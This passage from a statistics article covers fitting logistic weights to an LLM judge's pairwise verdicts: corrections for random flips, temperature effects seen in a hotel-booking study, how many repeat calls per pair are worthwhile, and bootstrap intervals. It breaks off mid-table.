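The values are for pairs near even. The last column is probably closer to real judges, since measured features rarely explain all the steady differences between pairs. But the inflation is hard to predict, because a researcher can't know the size of u in advance. Majority labels are therefore unsuitable for a team that wants single-call weights. They can also ruin the coverage of confidence intervals, as described in the section on resampling.

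Filtering has a similar effect. Some teams call the judge once in each order and discard the pair if the verdicts conflict. If only the features and the order affect the odds of a verdict, the odds among the remaining pairs are the product of the odds in the two orders, so the position effect cancels and every weight doubles.

### Random flips and the correction from surveys

So far p has described the judge's real behaviour. A researcher may prefer to think that the judge has a fixed underlying verdict on each pair and that a call sometimes gets it wrong. Let q be the chance that the underlying verdict favours the first response, given its features. If every call flips that verdict with the same probability e, the first response wins a call with probability

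(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − 2e)q

For pairs that are close to even, the weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of a single call. With e = 0.15, an underlying weight of 0.50 appears as 0.35. Averaging more calls doesn't correct this, because the average converges to the same shrunken curve, but taking the majority of three calls reduces the shrinkage by cutting the error rate from 15% to about 6%. Voting therefore brings the weights closer to their true values if the target is the underlying verdict, but distorts them if the target is a single call.

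Survey researchers have the same problem with human respondents. In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. The researcher estimates how much each attribute changes the share of respondents who choose a profile. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five choices, each respondent saw the first choice again with the profiles swapped between left and right. Depending on the study, 73% to 81% of respondents chose the same profile both times.

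This repetition is enough to estimate the error rate. If flips are independent, two answers disagree with probability d = 2e(1 − e), which gives

1 − 2e = √(1 − 2d)

Agreement averaged 77%, so d is 0.23 and the shrinkage factor is about 0.73. Clayton and colleagues divide each estimated effect by this factor, which makes the estimate about 36% larger.

Dividing by 1 − 2e is exact for differences in the share of choices, but not for logistic weights. With random flips at rate e, the chance of winning stays between e and 1 − e, whereas a logistic curve approaches 0 and 1. If the data include lopsided pairs, an ordinary logistic fit therefore shrinks the weights by more than the factor 1 − 2e. Fitting the curve e + (1 − 2e)σ(b + w·x) instead solves this.

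The correction also makes estimates noisier, because e is itself an estimate. In simulations with 1,000 respondents and error rates of 10% to 20%, Clayton and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the bias. It also reduced the total error, except when the effect was close to zero and the error rate was high. They bootstrap a corrected estimate by redrawing whole respondents and recomputing the correction each time. The equivalent for a judge is to redraw whole pairs with all their calls.

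The method assumes that a respondent's errors on the two occasions are independent, and that the chance of an error is not correlated with the preference. For people, the evidence supports a simple version of the second assumption, that the error rate is the same for every choice. Clayton and colleagues measured agreement on 48 combinations of news headlines and sources in two separate samples. If some combinations were harder, they should have had low agreement in both samples, but the correlation between the samples was only 0.23 and not statistically significant.

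Judges flip mostly on a minority of close pairs, which doesn't fit this pattern and makes the correction too strong. In the example where u has a standard deviation of 2, two calls on a pair with matching features would disagree about 30% of the time. The formula would then raise the length weight from 0.50 to 0.80, but the weight for the judge's favoured verdict is only 0.66.

Swapping the order for the repeat call makes the correction count position effects as random error. A judge that always chose the first position would contradict itself on every swapped repeat, so 1 − 2d would be −1, which has no real square root. A team that wants to use the correction should make both calls in the same order and deal with position separately.

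Whether to correct at all depends on where the randomness comes from. Clayton and colleagues say researchers should avoid the correction if people choose whatever has the highest utility at that moment, part of that utility is random, and people make no other errors. They reject this account for typical surveys, but it describes a single-token judge well, since sampling a token is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and taking the largest. The randomness is then part of the judge's behaviour, so a team that wants to predict single calls has no error to correct.

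They also consider people who choose each option with a probability equal to the strength of their preference for it. In this case they do recommend correcting, because they define the true preference as whichever option the person favours more than half the time. A single-token judge also fits this description. The team can't tell from the verdicts alone which reading applies, so it has to choose its target first.

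### A test on booking agents

Little has been published on how temperature changes fitted weights. The closest test is in *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which fits the same kind of regression to the choices of language models that book hotel rooms. The results may not carry over to judges of text, because these models choose products based on a short list of labelled attributes, and their choices have no correct answer.

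Kireyev tested 28 models on choices among 179 real hotels in New York City. The main analysis uses 450 pairs of hotels, each shown four times with new prices, review scores and other details. Every choice appeared in both orders, giving 3,600 answers per model. The models replied with a single letter at temperature 0. For each model, Kireyev fitted a logistic regression with an intercept for position and weights for attributes such as the logarithm of price and the review score.

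Five models nearly always chose the hotel listed first. For the rest, Kireyev estimated uncertainty with 500 rounds of a cluster bootstrap, which resampled hotel pairs with all their answers. Each round used the same resampled pairs for every model, so it also produced a ranking. The middle 95% of a model's ranks form its rank interval. The ratio of the review weight to the price weight, multiplied by a typical price of $250, gives the price increase in dollars that one more point of review score offsets in a model's choices.

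| Model | Price weight (95% interval) | Rank by price weight (interval) | Dollars per review point (95% interval) | Rank by dollars (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 (−8.08 to −6.29) | 1 (1–1) | 107 (94–121) | 19 (18–19) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 (−2.86 to −2.13) | 8 (8–10) | 500 (446–572) | 5 (3–5) |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.59 (−1.80 to −1.41) | 12 (12–13) | 127 (109–147) | 17 (16–19) |
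| Gemma3 4B | −1.33 (−1.55 to −1.11) | 14 (13–14) | 337 (291–396) | 9 (8–10) |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 (−1.04 to −0.50) | 17 (15–19) | 1,071 (819–1,574) | 1 (1–1) |

The ranking by price weight covers 23 models, while the ranking by dollars covers the 20 models whose price and review weights were both clearly different from zero.

Kireyev then reran seven of the models at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. Two of them had responded to the hotels' attributes at temperature 0. Qwen3 4B's price weight shrank from −1.59 to −1.42, as expected, but the change is small and could be due to chance. Gemma3 4B's nearly doubled, from −1.33 to −2.51, when it should have shrunk. For a single-token answer, sampling could cause this only if the model's close choices at temperature 0 tended to go against its clear ones. Something else may also have changed between the two runs.

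With a price weight of −2.51, Gemma3 4B would have ranked eighth among the models tested at temperature 0, far outside its rank interval of 13 to 14. The interval was not wrong, but it shows only how the rank might change with other hotel pairs at the same temperature, because resampling can't capture the effect of temperature when every verdict was collected at the same setting.

Kireyev interprets the change in Gemma3 4B as a change of scale rather than preference. That would mean all its weights grew by the same factor, but the comparison gives only the price weight at 0.7, so it doesn't test whether the ratios between weights stayed fixed. The quality of the fit suggests the ratios may have changed. Pseudo-R², which is 0 when the attributes predict nothing and 1 when they predict every choice, rose from 0.216 to 0.280. If every weight had nearly doubled, it should have risen to roughly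 0.4, assuming the weighted sums follow a bell curve.

This doesn't directly test the 1/T rule either, because the rule gives no finite weight at temperature 0. A direct test would require fitting all the weights at two temperatures above zero, such as 0.5 and 1.

Temperature 0 can make a small position effect look very large. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the five models that followed position, chose the first hotel 98.5% of the time at temperature 0 but only 52.2% of the time at 0.7. If its preference for the first position was the same on every pair, a logit gap of about 0.06 would explain both figures. The other four models still chose the first hotel at least 89% of the time at 0.7, so their position effects were much larger.

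### Comparing ratios when settings differ

When two sets of weights come from different temperatures or different ways of counting votes, the team should compare the ratios of the weights, not their sizes. In the single-token model, changing the temperature, taking a majority vote or adding random flips changes the steepness of the curve, but the probability still depends on the same weighted sum. The ratios therefore stay about the same if u is unrelated to the features, and exactly the same if the feature differences also follow a joint normal distribution.

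Ratios are also useful for comparing two judges at the same settings, because the less consistent judge tends to have smaller weights on all features. In the hotel data, GPT-5.4's price weight is more than four times Qwen3 4B's, mainly because GPT-5.4 chooses more consistently. The ratio of the review weight to the price weight values a review point at $107 for GPT-5.4 and $127 for Qwen3 4B, and the intervals overlap. Across the 20 models, Kireyev found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how consistently a model chose and how it traded price against quality.

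Differences in how consistently groups answer can reverse a comparison between them. Clayton and colleagues corrected 1,870 differences between groups of survey respondents, using a separate error rate for each group. The correction enlarged 82% of the differences, reduced about 12%, and changed which group had the larger effect in the remaining 5%.

A ratio of two weights is unreliable when its denominator is poorly estimated. When Kireyev presented the hotels in a structured data format, Phi-4 Mini's price weight was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.14, so dividing by it gave a meaningless ratio. It is best to divide by a feature whose weight is many standard errors from zero, and to recompute the ratio in every bootstrap round.

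Changing the prompt can still change the ratios. When Kireyev asked five models at temperature 0 to reason before choosing, Phi-4 Mini's price for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147, and the other four models' prices also fell. Telling Gemma2 9B that it was booking for a value-conscious client raised its price from $70 to $215. These are changes in the models' preferences, so adjusting for scale will not remove them.

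## How many repeated verdicts a stable weight needs

The team's length weight of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.10, from 1,000 pairs with one call each. With another 1,000 calls, the team could judge the same pairs again or judge 1,000 new ones. New pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.071. Second calls on the old pairs will usually reduce it less, by an amount that depends on ρ, the between-pair share. This is the share of the model's residual variance that stays with a pair however often the team repeats the call. Yagubyan's figure of 11 calls can't be used here because it applies to majority labels.

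### A pair part and a call part

Let p be a pair's verdict probability, as before, and let π = σ(b + w·x) be the probability that the fitted model gives for it. If s of the k calls favour the first response, the model misses the observed share by s/k − π. This leftover has two pieces:

s/k − π = (p − π) + (s/k − p)

The difference p − π doesn't depend on the number of calls. It is positive when something outside the features, such as a joke that works, makes the judge favour the first response more than the model predicts. The difference s/k − p comes from random variation between calls, and its variance is p(1−p)/k. For a pair with p = 0.9 and π = 0.6, (p − π)² is 0.09. The variance of s/k − p is also 0.09 with one call, but falls to 0.009 with ten.

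Logistic regression chooses the weights that leave the leftovers uncorrelated with every feature. Each leftover therefore nudges the length weight, in proportion to its own size and to x̃, the part of the pair's length difference that the other features can't predict. If the pairs are independent, the variances of these nudges add up:

Var(ŵ) ≈ Σ x̃² [(p − π)² + p(1 − p)/k] / [Σ x̃² π(1 − π)]²

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because the version for all the weights at once has a matrix of squared residuals between two copies of another matrix.

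Suppose the model is right on average, so that among pairs to which it gives 60%, p does average 0.6. The pair part and the call part then add up to π(1−π) when k is 1, and ρ is the pair part's share of that total. If this share is the same whatever the features of the pair, the formula becomes

Var(ŵ) ≈ [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] / Σ x̃² π(1 − π)

With one call per pair, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is the ordinary one, roughly 1 / (N × v × (1 − R²)), where v is the average of π(1−π). Making k calls per pair multiplies the single-call standard error by √(ρ + (1−ρ)/k).

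The assumption that the split is unrelated to the features can fail. If the judge's repeated verdicts differ mostly on pairs of similar length, extra calls will stabilize the length weight less than the short formula predicts, because those pairs have a small x̃ and hardly affect that weight.

If the weighted sum were exact, every p would equal its π and ρ would be 0. The variance would then fall in proportion to 1/(Nk), and a second call on an old pair would reduce it as much as a first call on a new one. At the other extreme, a judge that never changes its verdict on a pair has ρ = 1, and repeat calls add nothing.

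ρ depends on the features as well as the judge. Adding a feature that captures something the judge consistently responds to makes p − π smaller and so lowers ρ, even though the judge's behaviour hasn't changed. A team therefore can't use a value of ρ from a study that used other features.

On its engineering blog, the job-search company Indeed reported testing the same multiplier on averages instead of weights. It ran five small models five times each, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured the difference in accuracy between the two prompts. Estimates of ρ ran from about 0 to 0.89. At 0.89, the formula predicts that five runs shrink the confidence interval to 95% of its single-run width, and the observed figure was 97%. At 0.02, both figures were 46%. The largest error among the ten comparisons was a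 predicted 58% against an observed 52%. The formula is exact for averages but only a first-order approximation for a nonlinear quantity like a logistic weight.

### Estimating ρ from two calls per pair

One call per pair can't separate the two parts. Anand (2026) makes the same point in *Ask Which, Not How Good* about benchmarks scored by language models: "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". In a study of 350,000 judgments, Anand therefore collected every score three times. Few published results allow the same check, since fewer than a quarter of the 628 papers Anand audited stated whether they ran the evaluation more than once.

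Two calls are enough. They disagree with probability 2p(1−p), so half the disagreement rate d estimates the average call part, and

ρ = 1 − d / (2v)

Suppose the team judges its 1,000 pairs a second time and 15% of the verdicts change. The call part is then 0.075. If v is 0.20, the pair part is 0.125 and ρ is 0.625. Sampling error in d gives the estimate of ρ a standard error of about 0.03. With 200 pairs it would be about 0.06, which is good enough for planning.

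Averaging the two verdicts and squaring the leftover overestimates ρ, because the square still contains half of the call part. The team would get (0.125 + 0.0375) / 0.20, or 0.81. Multiplying the two calls' leftovers avoids this. The luck in one call is independent of the luck in the other, so the average product estimates the pair part directly. Weighting each product by x̃² and dividing the average of the weighted products by the average of x̃²π(1−π) gives a ρ specific to the length weight and removes the assumption that the split is unrelated to the features.

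Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how large the error can be in practice. They measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt. As a control, they labelled identical prompts as if they were different wordings, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per label, the naive estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.0406, while an estimate based on agreement between distinct calls was −0.0053. When they compared real wordings, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive than Gemma-3 under the naive estimate but less sensitive under the corrected one. An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero will sometimes be negative, and so will ρ when the features explain almost everything. For planning, a slightly negative ρ can be treated as zero.

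The disagreement rate from two rounds of calls gives the team the rerun standard deviation to within about 4%. Refitting the weights after each round and measuring the scatter among ten refitted weights would give it to within about 24%. Wang shows that using scatter is inefficient with an artificial benchmark of 100 questions, each answered by coin flip in five runs. The noise estimate based on the averages of the five runs was about 500 times as variable as the one based on changes on individual questions.

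Each repeat call also has to reach the model. Anand's requests passed through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the model, and at first it returned stored copies of earlier replies in 99.8% of the repeats. The fault was visible in the logged response identifiers. A team that missed it would find almost no disagreement between repeats, conclude that ρ is close to 1, and stop repeating calls for the wrong reason.

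The disagreement rates of real judges imply very different values of ρ. If v is 0.20 in every case, the roughly 6% disagreement that Norman and colleagues found at temperature 0 on MT-Bench gives a ρ of 0.86. The 18% for Yagubyan's judges gives 0.55, and the 26% or more for Haldar and Hockenmaier's most consistent judge gives at most 0.35. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, all through one cloud platform. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, which would put ρ above 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

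### Two meanings of "stopped moving"

With ρ = 0.625, extra calls have the following effect on the length weight.

| Calls per pair | Standard error for new pairs | Standard deviation between reruns on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| No limit | 0.079 | 0 |

The last column uses only the call part, so it is 0.100 × √(0.375/k). If the team makes ten calls per pair and then repeats the whole exercise, the two length weights will typically agree to within a few hundredths. The weight will look settled, but a team with another 1,000 pairs from the same source could easily get 0.40 or 0.60, because 0.081 of uncertainty remains and more calls can remove almost none of it. Doubling the number of pairs, with one call each, reduces the uncertainty to 0.071, which is lower than any number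 of calls on the original pairs can reach.

The relevant column depends on the claim. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. A candidate needs to know only those questions, so variation between possible question sets doesn't matter. Similarly, a developer who wants to know what a judge rewarded in one existing training set can use the last column, but a developer who wants to know what the judge rewards in general needs the middle one.

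In Ayyagari's leaderboards, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, ten models ranked in the same order in all ten reruns. Yet a bootstrap over prompts and runs couldn't separate four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of prompts, so rerunning the judge would not separate those pairs.

Lowering the temperature also makes reruns agree, but it does so by turning call variance into pair variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between answers disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and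 repeating the questions can't reduce it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

The trade-off is less one-sided for a weight, because a lower temperature also makes the weight larger. If the peculiarities of each pair have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, ρ is about 0.4 at temperature 1. The standard error at temperature 0, relative to the size of the weight, is then about three quarters of the relative error from a single call at temperature 1. Four calls at temperature 1 make the relative error slightly smaller still, and the weight then describes the judge at temperature 1 rather than at a temperature the team may never use.

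### Why ten ratings can be worth fewer than two

Collecting k verdicts on a pair reduces the variance as much as k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent verdicts would. For the team's ten verdicts per pair, that is 1.5 independent verdicts, and more calls can't raise it above 1/ρ, or 1.6.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeated ratings were equivalent to a similarly small number of independent ones. They had seven open-weight models judge whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, using three versions of the prompt and collecting ten ratings per item at temperature 0.7. On a set of 150 items in which about half the responses were correct, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Neither model size nor model family predicted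 ρ. For the most repetitive model with the standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

Treating such ratings as independent would understate the standard error by a median factor of 2.7 across the 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. A model of the judge's errors that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers, and none of the 42 contained the rate computed from human labels. The team would have much the same problem if it made ten calls per pair and entered them as 10,000 separate rows. The software would report a standard error of 0.032 for a weight whose real standard error is 0.081.

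But the two versions of ρ measure different things. Zhang and Martinez wanted to recover the truth about each item, so they computed ρ among items with the same correct answer. Their ρ therefore counts any steady difference in how a judge treats two correct responses as error. Someone fitting weights wants to measure part of that difference. If a judge regularly rejects correct answers because they are long, Zhang and Martinez's ρ rises. A regression that includes length attributes this effect to the length weight, and only the remaining differences contribute to ρ.

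In the running example, if each response wins half the time, a verdict has a variance of 0.25. The features explain 0.05 of this, the peculiarities of the pairs 0.125 and variation between calls 0.075. Without the features, ρ would be 0.70 and ten verdicts on a pair would be worth 1.4 independent ones. With them, ρ is 0.625 and ten verdicts are worth 1.5. If better features reduced v from 0.20 to 0.12, ρ would fall to 0.375 and ten verdicts would be worth 2.3. Repeated calls therefore become more useful as the model of the judge improves.

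Zhang and Martinez also advise at least five ratings per item, because they have to infer the unknown correct answers and the judge's error rates together with ρ. They prove that with four ratings, two different sets of values can fit the counts equally well. A regression on features has no hidden answers to infer, so their advice doesn't contradict the claim that two are enough. Their ratings cover 250 items of one kind, with answers that are either right or wrong, and they don't claim that the numbers apply elsewhere. A judge's verdicts will probably vary more when it chooses between two decent essays.

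### Calls or pairs on a fixed budget

If adding a new pair required only the call that judges it, one call per pair would be best at any ρ above 0. Research on human raters supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same total number of ratings and found that rating n documents once each was consistently more stable than rating n/2 documents twice each.

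*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion for tests of whether one model outperforms another. With the total number of responses fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the results more reproducible than spreading the responses over more items. The disagreement may come from the choice of metric. A metric that first combines an item's responses into one label changes as responses are added, just as majority voting changes what a weight describes. The variance formula for weights fitted to all the verdicts doesn't cover such cases.

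New pairs do usually cost something, since somebody has to obtain a prompt, generate two responses and measure the features. Let r be that cost, in units of one call to the judge. Judging N pairs k times costs N(r + k), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(r + k) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Multiplying out gives a term ρk that grows with k and a term (1−ρ)r/k that shrinks. The product is smallest where these two are equal:

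k* = √( r × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Survey designers use the same rule to decide how many people to interview in each village when travel is expensive. With ρ = 0.625, k* is 2.4 when a new pair costs as much as 10 calls. It is about 10 when a new pair costs as much as 174 calls, the number that *JudgeProfile* uses to measure the features of one pair. In the next table, the team has a budget that would pay for 1,000 pairs with one call each.

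| Calls per pair | Pairs, if a new pair costs 10 calls | Standard error | Pairs, if a new pair costs 174 calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 917 | 0.094 | 994 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 846 | 0.094 | 989 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 733 | 0.098 | 978 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 550 | 0.110 | 951 | 0.083 |

When a new pair costs 10 times as much as a call, the best design improves on single calls by only 6%, and ten calls per pair are worse than one. When it costs 174 times as much, the gain is 17%, but three calls already provide most of it. A mistake in ρ therefore does little harm as long as k stays moderate. The (k+1)th call is worth making if the cost ratio r is greater than k(k+1)ρ/(1−ρ), so for the team a second call is worth making only if a new pair costs more than 3.3 times as much as a call.

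Pairs can receive different numbers of calls. To score every item accurately, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes sending each new call to the item with the largest variance relative to the number of calls it has already received. For a weight, extra calls help most on pairs where the judge's verdict varies between calls and x̃ is large, because chance variation in those verdicts moves the weight most. Even perfect targeting reduces only the call part of the variance, which is 37.5% of the total in the running example.

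Targeting can also bias the weights. Suppose the team calls the judge twice on each pair, makes a third call only if the first two disagree, and enters the share of verdicts for the first response. A pair with p = 0.6 then gets an average share of 0.616, because the calls stop early when the first two happen to agree. Near-even pairs yield weights about 17% too large. Entering every call as its own row doesn't fix this, since close pairs would then count for more than clear ones. A safer method is to choose the number of calls for each pair from separate pilot calls, leave the pilot calls out of the fit, and give every pair the same total weight.

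### A pilot and a stopping rule

A team that wants a length weight with a standard error of 0.05 could proceed as follows.

1. Decide whether the weight has to hold for new pairs or only for the pairs at hand. For the pairs at hand, only the call part matters, and the remaining steps reduce to choosing k.
2. Draw about 200 pairs at random and call the judge twice on each, with the same settings and response order and with caching off. Check that the response identifiers differ.
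3. Fit the model and compute v, d and ρ. With a dozen features and only 200 pairs, the fitted probabilities follow the pilot's own verdicts too closely, so v and ρ will come out slightly low.
4. Work out k* from the cost of a pair, and compare the whole numbers on either side of it.
5. Find the number of pairs that gives the required standard error at that k, then collect them all before looking at the weights.
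6. Estimate the standard error again from the full data. If it is still too large, add pairs.

In the running example, the team cannot reach 0.05 with 1,000 pairs, because even unlimited calls per pair leave 0.079. It needs 4,000 pairs with one call each, 3,250 with two or 3,000 with three. If a new pair costs as much as 10 calls, the single-call design costs as much as 44,000 calls and the other two cost as much as 39,000 each.

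Under Miller's criterion, the team should stop adding calls when the call variance divided by k is much smaller than the variance between questions. For the team, these values are 0.375/k and 0.625. At three calls per pair, the first is a fifth of the second, and seven more calls per pair would reduce the standard error by only 6%. If instead the weight only has to be stable across reruns on the same 1,000 pairs, getting the rerun standard deviation below 0.02 takes ten calls per pair.

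Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, and Indeed suggests starting with three to five. Five runs help describe how a judge behaves on individual items. But ρ is an average over pairs, so two calls on each of 200 pairs are more informative for estimating it than five calls on each of 80.

For a formal test, Indeed advises fixing k in advance. A team that keeps adding calls or pairs until the interval for the length weight excludes zero will find an effect too often, even if the judge ignores length.

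### Reading the probability from the judge's tokens

Some judges make repeated calls unnecessary. If the judge answers with a single token, the model has already computed a probability for each possible answer before it draws one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses these probabilities for a judge that answers yes or no, and the same formula works for pairs:

p = q(first) / (q(first) + q(second))

Here q(first) is the total probability of all the tokens that name the first response, such as the letter A with and without a space before it, and q(second) is the same for the second response. The team uses p in the regression in place of the share s/k. This removes the call part, so one call per pair gives the standard error of 0.079 that sampling would reach only with unlimited calls. It also gives ρ without repeated verdicts, because the call part is the average of p(1−p). If only one token names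 each response, the team can get the probability at another temperature T by dividing the log-odds of p by T.

In Miller's example with evenly spread chances, sampling twice instead of once reduces the variance of an average score by a third. Sampling four times reduces it by half, and six times by five ninths. Reading the probabilities instead of sampling reduces it by two thirds.

Access is one obstacle. The commercial interface that *Auditing the Judge* examined returns only the 20 most likely tokens, and many providers return none. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) therefore tested only open-weight models, of up to 8 billion parameters, in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They also found that some judges begin their reply with something other than the requested character, even when the prompt asks for exactly one. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 models did so on 12% to 49% of pairs.

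Comparing the probabilities of the two verdict tokens anyway gives a poor answer. Villuri and colleagues showed the judge 924 such pairs in both orders. The response favoured by the more likely token changed with the order on 89.7% of them, against 47.5% when the judge could finish its answer. In nearly every reversal, the token had favoured whichever response came first. In a regression, these pairs would inflate the position intercept and pull the other weights towards zero.

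The rate of such failures is hard to predict. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the verdict labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were changed to 1 and 2. A judge that begins with a verdict may also contradict it later in the same answer, which happened on up to 5.5% of pairs. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge begins with a verdict token. They also suggest generating a full answer only when it does not, which avoided 85.5% of the generation in their tests. The pairs that need a full answer still contribute call variance to a weight, so those are the pairs on which repeated calls are worthwhile.

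Token probabilities don't help with a judge that writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use them to find out whether a judge had seriously considered another verdict, but the required output put the reasoning first, and that reasoning had already settled the answer by the time the model reached the verdict token. The token probabilities then describe the verdict given that one piece of reasoning, and a new call could produce different reasoning and the opposite verdict. The team has to sample whole answers to average over these differences in reasoning. Long answers also make each call more expensive relative to a new pair, which lowers r and the best number of calls per pair.

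## What to resample when bootstrapping the weights

Suppose the team calls the judge five times on each of its 1,000 pairs. The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.084 for the length weight, but it applies only to a plain logistic regression. If the team also tunes a penalty or drops weak features, it needs the bootstrap and must decide what to redraw. Its 5,000 verdicts come in groups of five, so it could redraw the pairs, the verdicts within each pair, or all the verdicts individually. The resulting standard error ranges from less than 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the choice.

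### The algorithm

The following version gives intervals that apply to new pairs from the same source.

1. Draw 1,000 pairs at random, with replacement, from the team's 1,000.
2. Give each drawn pair its features, its presentation order and all five of its verdicts. A pair that comes up twice enters twice, with the same five verdicts each time.
3. Repeat every step in which the data influenced a choice. Rescale the features, tune the penalty and select the features again, using only the redrawn pairs.
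4. Refit the model and store all the weights from this draw together.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a few thousand times.

In step 3, repeating the feature selection can matter much more than repeating the rescaling. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation of the length differences is uncertain by only about 2%, so rescaling moves a weight of 0.50 by about 0.01. But if the team kept 12 of 40 candidate features, a bootstrap that refits only those 12 keeps the list fixed, although other pairs would have produced a different list. To include this variation, the team can repeat the selection in every draw and store a zero for each feature that drops out.

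Teams usually tune the penalty by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. All copies of a redrawn pair have to stay on the same side of that split. Otherwise cross-validation tests the model on pairs it has already fitted and picks a penalty that is too weak.

Step 4 keeps each draw's weights together, so the team can also compute ratios of weights and rank the features within each draw, then take the middle 95% of the results. Kireyev did this with the hotel data.

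To compare two judges on the same pairs, the team should use the same redrawn pairs for both and store the difference between their weights for each draw. If the two length weights have a correlation of 0.6 across draws, the standard error of the difference is 0.075, versus 0.118 if the team bootstraps the judges separately. Indeed paired its two prompts in this way. On 1,351 maths questions, Qwen 3 8B scored 1.0 percentage point lower when it reasoned step by step, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points.

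### Turning the draws into an interval

The simplest interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the stored weights. A few hundred draws are enough for this, since 200 give the standard deviation to within about 5%.

A percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored weights. It can be lopsided if the weights are. Raising e to the power of its endpoints gives the percentile interval for the odds multiplier. But the endpoints depend on the few draws in the tails, so this method needs more draws. For the length weight, each endpoint has a random error of about 0.005 with 2,000 draws and about 0.016 with 200.

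The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, also uses percentiles of the stored weights but adjusts which ones. The lower endpoint is the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

and the upper endpoint has +1.96 in place of −1.96. Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The correction z₀ is the position that matches the share of stored weights below the original estimate, and a measures how the standard error changes with the size of the weight. If 54% of the stored weights are below the original estimate, z₀ is 0.10. With an a of 0.02, the interval runs from the 4.5th to the 98.8th percentile. To estimate a, the team leaves out each pair in turn and refits, which takes another 1,000 fits.

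In a simulation by Indeed, BCa made no measurable difference to intervals for accuracy. For Cohen's kappa, which is a ratio and can be skewed, it raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Indeed warns that BCa's corrections are least precise in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, measures each stored weight w* in units of its own standard error:

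t* = (w* − ŵ) / SE*

The interval runs from ŵ − t*₉₇.₅ × SE to ŵ − t*₂.₅ × SE, where t*₂.₅ and t*₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values and SE is the standard error from the original data. The upper percentile sets the lower endpoint because a draw that overshoots the original estimate shows how far that estimate could overshoot the true weight.

In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) recommend this method for data with few clusters. A cluster is a group of observations whose errors may be related, such as all the calls on one pair. They found that with 5 to 30 clusters, standard tests can reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and that studentised bootstraps can bring the rate back to 5%. The theoretical reason is that the error in a studentised interval's coverage shrinks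 faster as the number of clusters grows. BCa has the same advantage in theory, but in one simulation study they review, its coverage was too low with skewed data and few clusters.

SE* must itself allow for clusters, for example by using the sandwich formula. Cameron and colleagues describe an earlier study that used ordinary standard errors inside the bootstrap and got worse results than cluster-robust standard errors give without a bootstrap.

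| Interval | Draws needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 200 to 500 | None |
| Percentile | About 2,000 | None |
| BCa | About 5,000 | One refit for each pair left out |
| Studentised | About 2,000 | A cluster-robust standard error in every draw |

With 1,000 pairs and a well-behaved weight, the four intervals will be almost the same. What the team redraws matters much more.

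### Why whole pairs work

Indeed compared several resampling schemes on a simulated model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. In one set of 2,000 trials, each with 200 inputs and five calls per input, Indeed computed a 95% interval from 5,000 draws under each scheme. A sound method's interval should contain the true 70% in about 95% of trials.

The next table gives the results, with "pair" in place of "input". The last column applies the variance formula to the team's 1,000 pairs with five calls each, and its figures are not from Indeed.

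| What each draw contains | Coverage | Average width (percentage points) | Standard error of the team's length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
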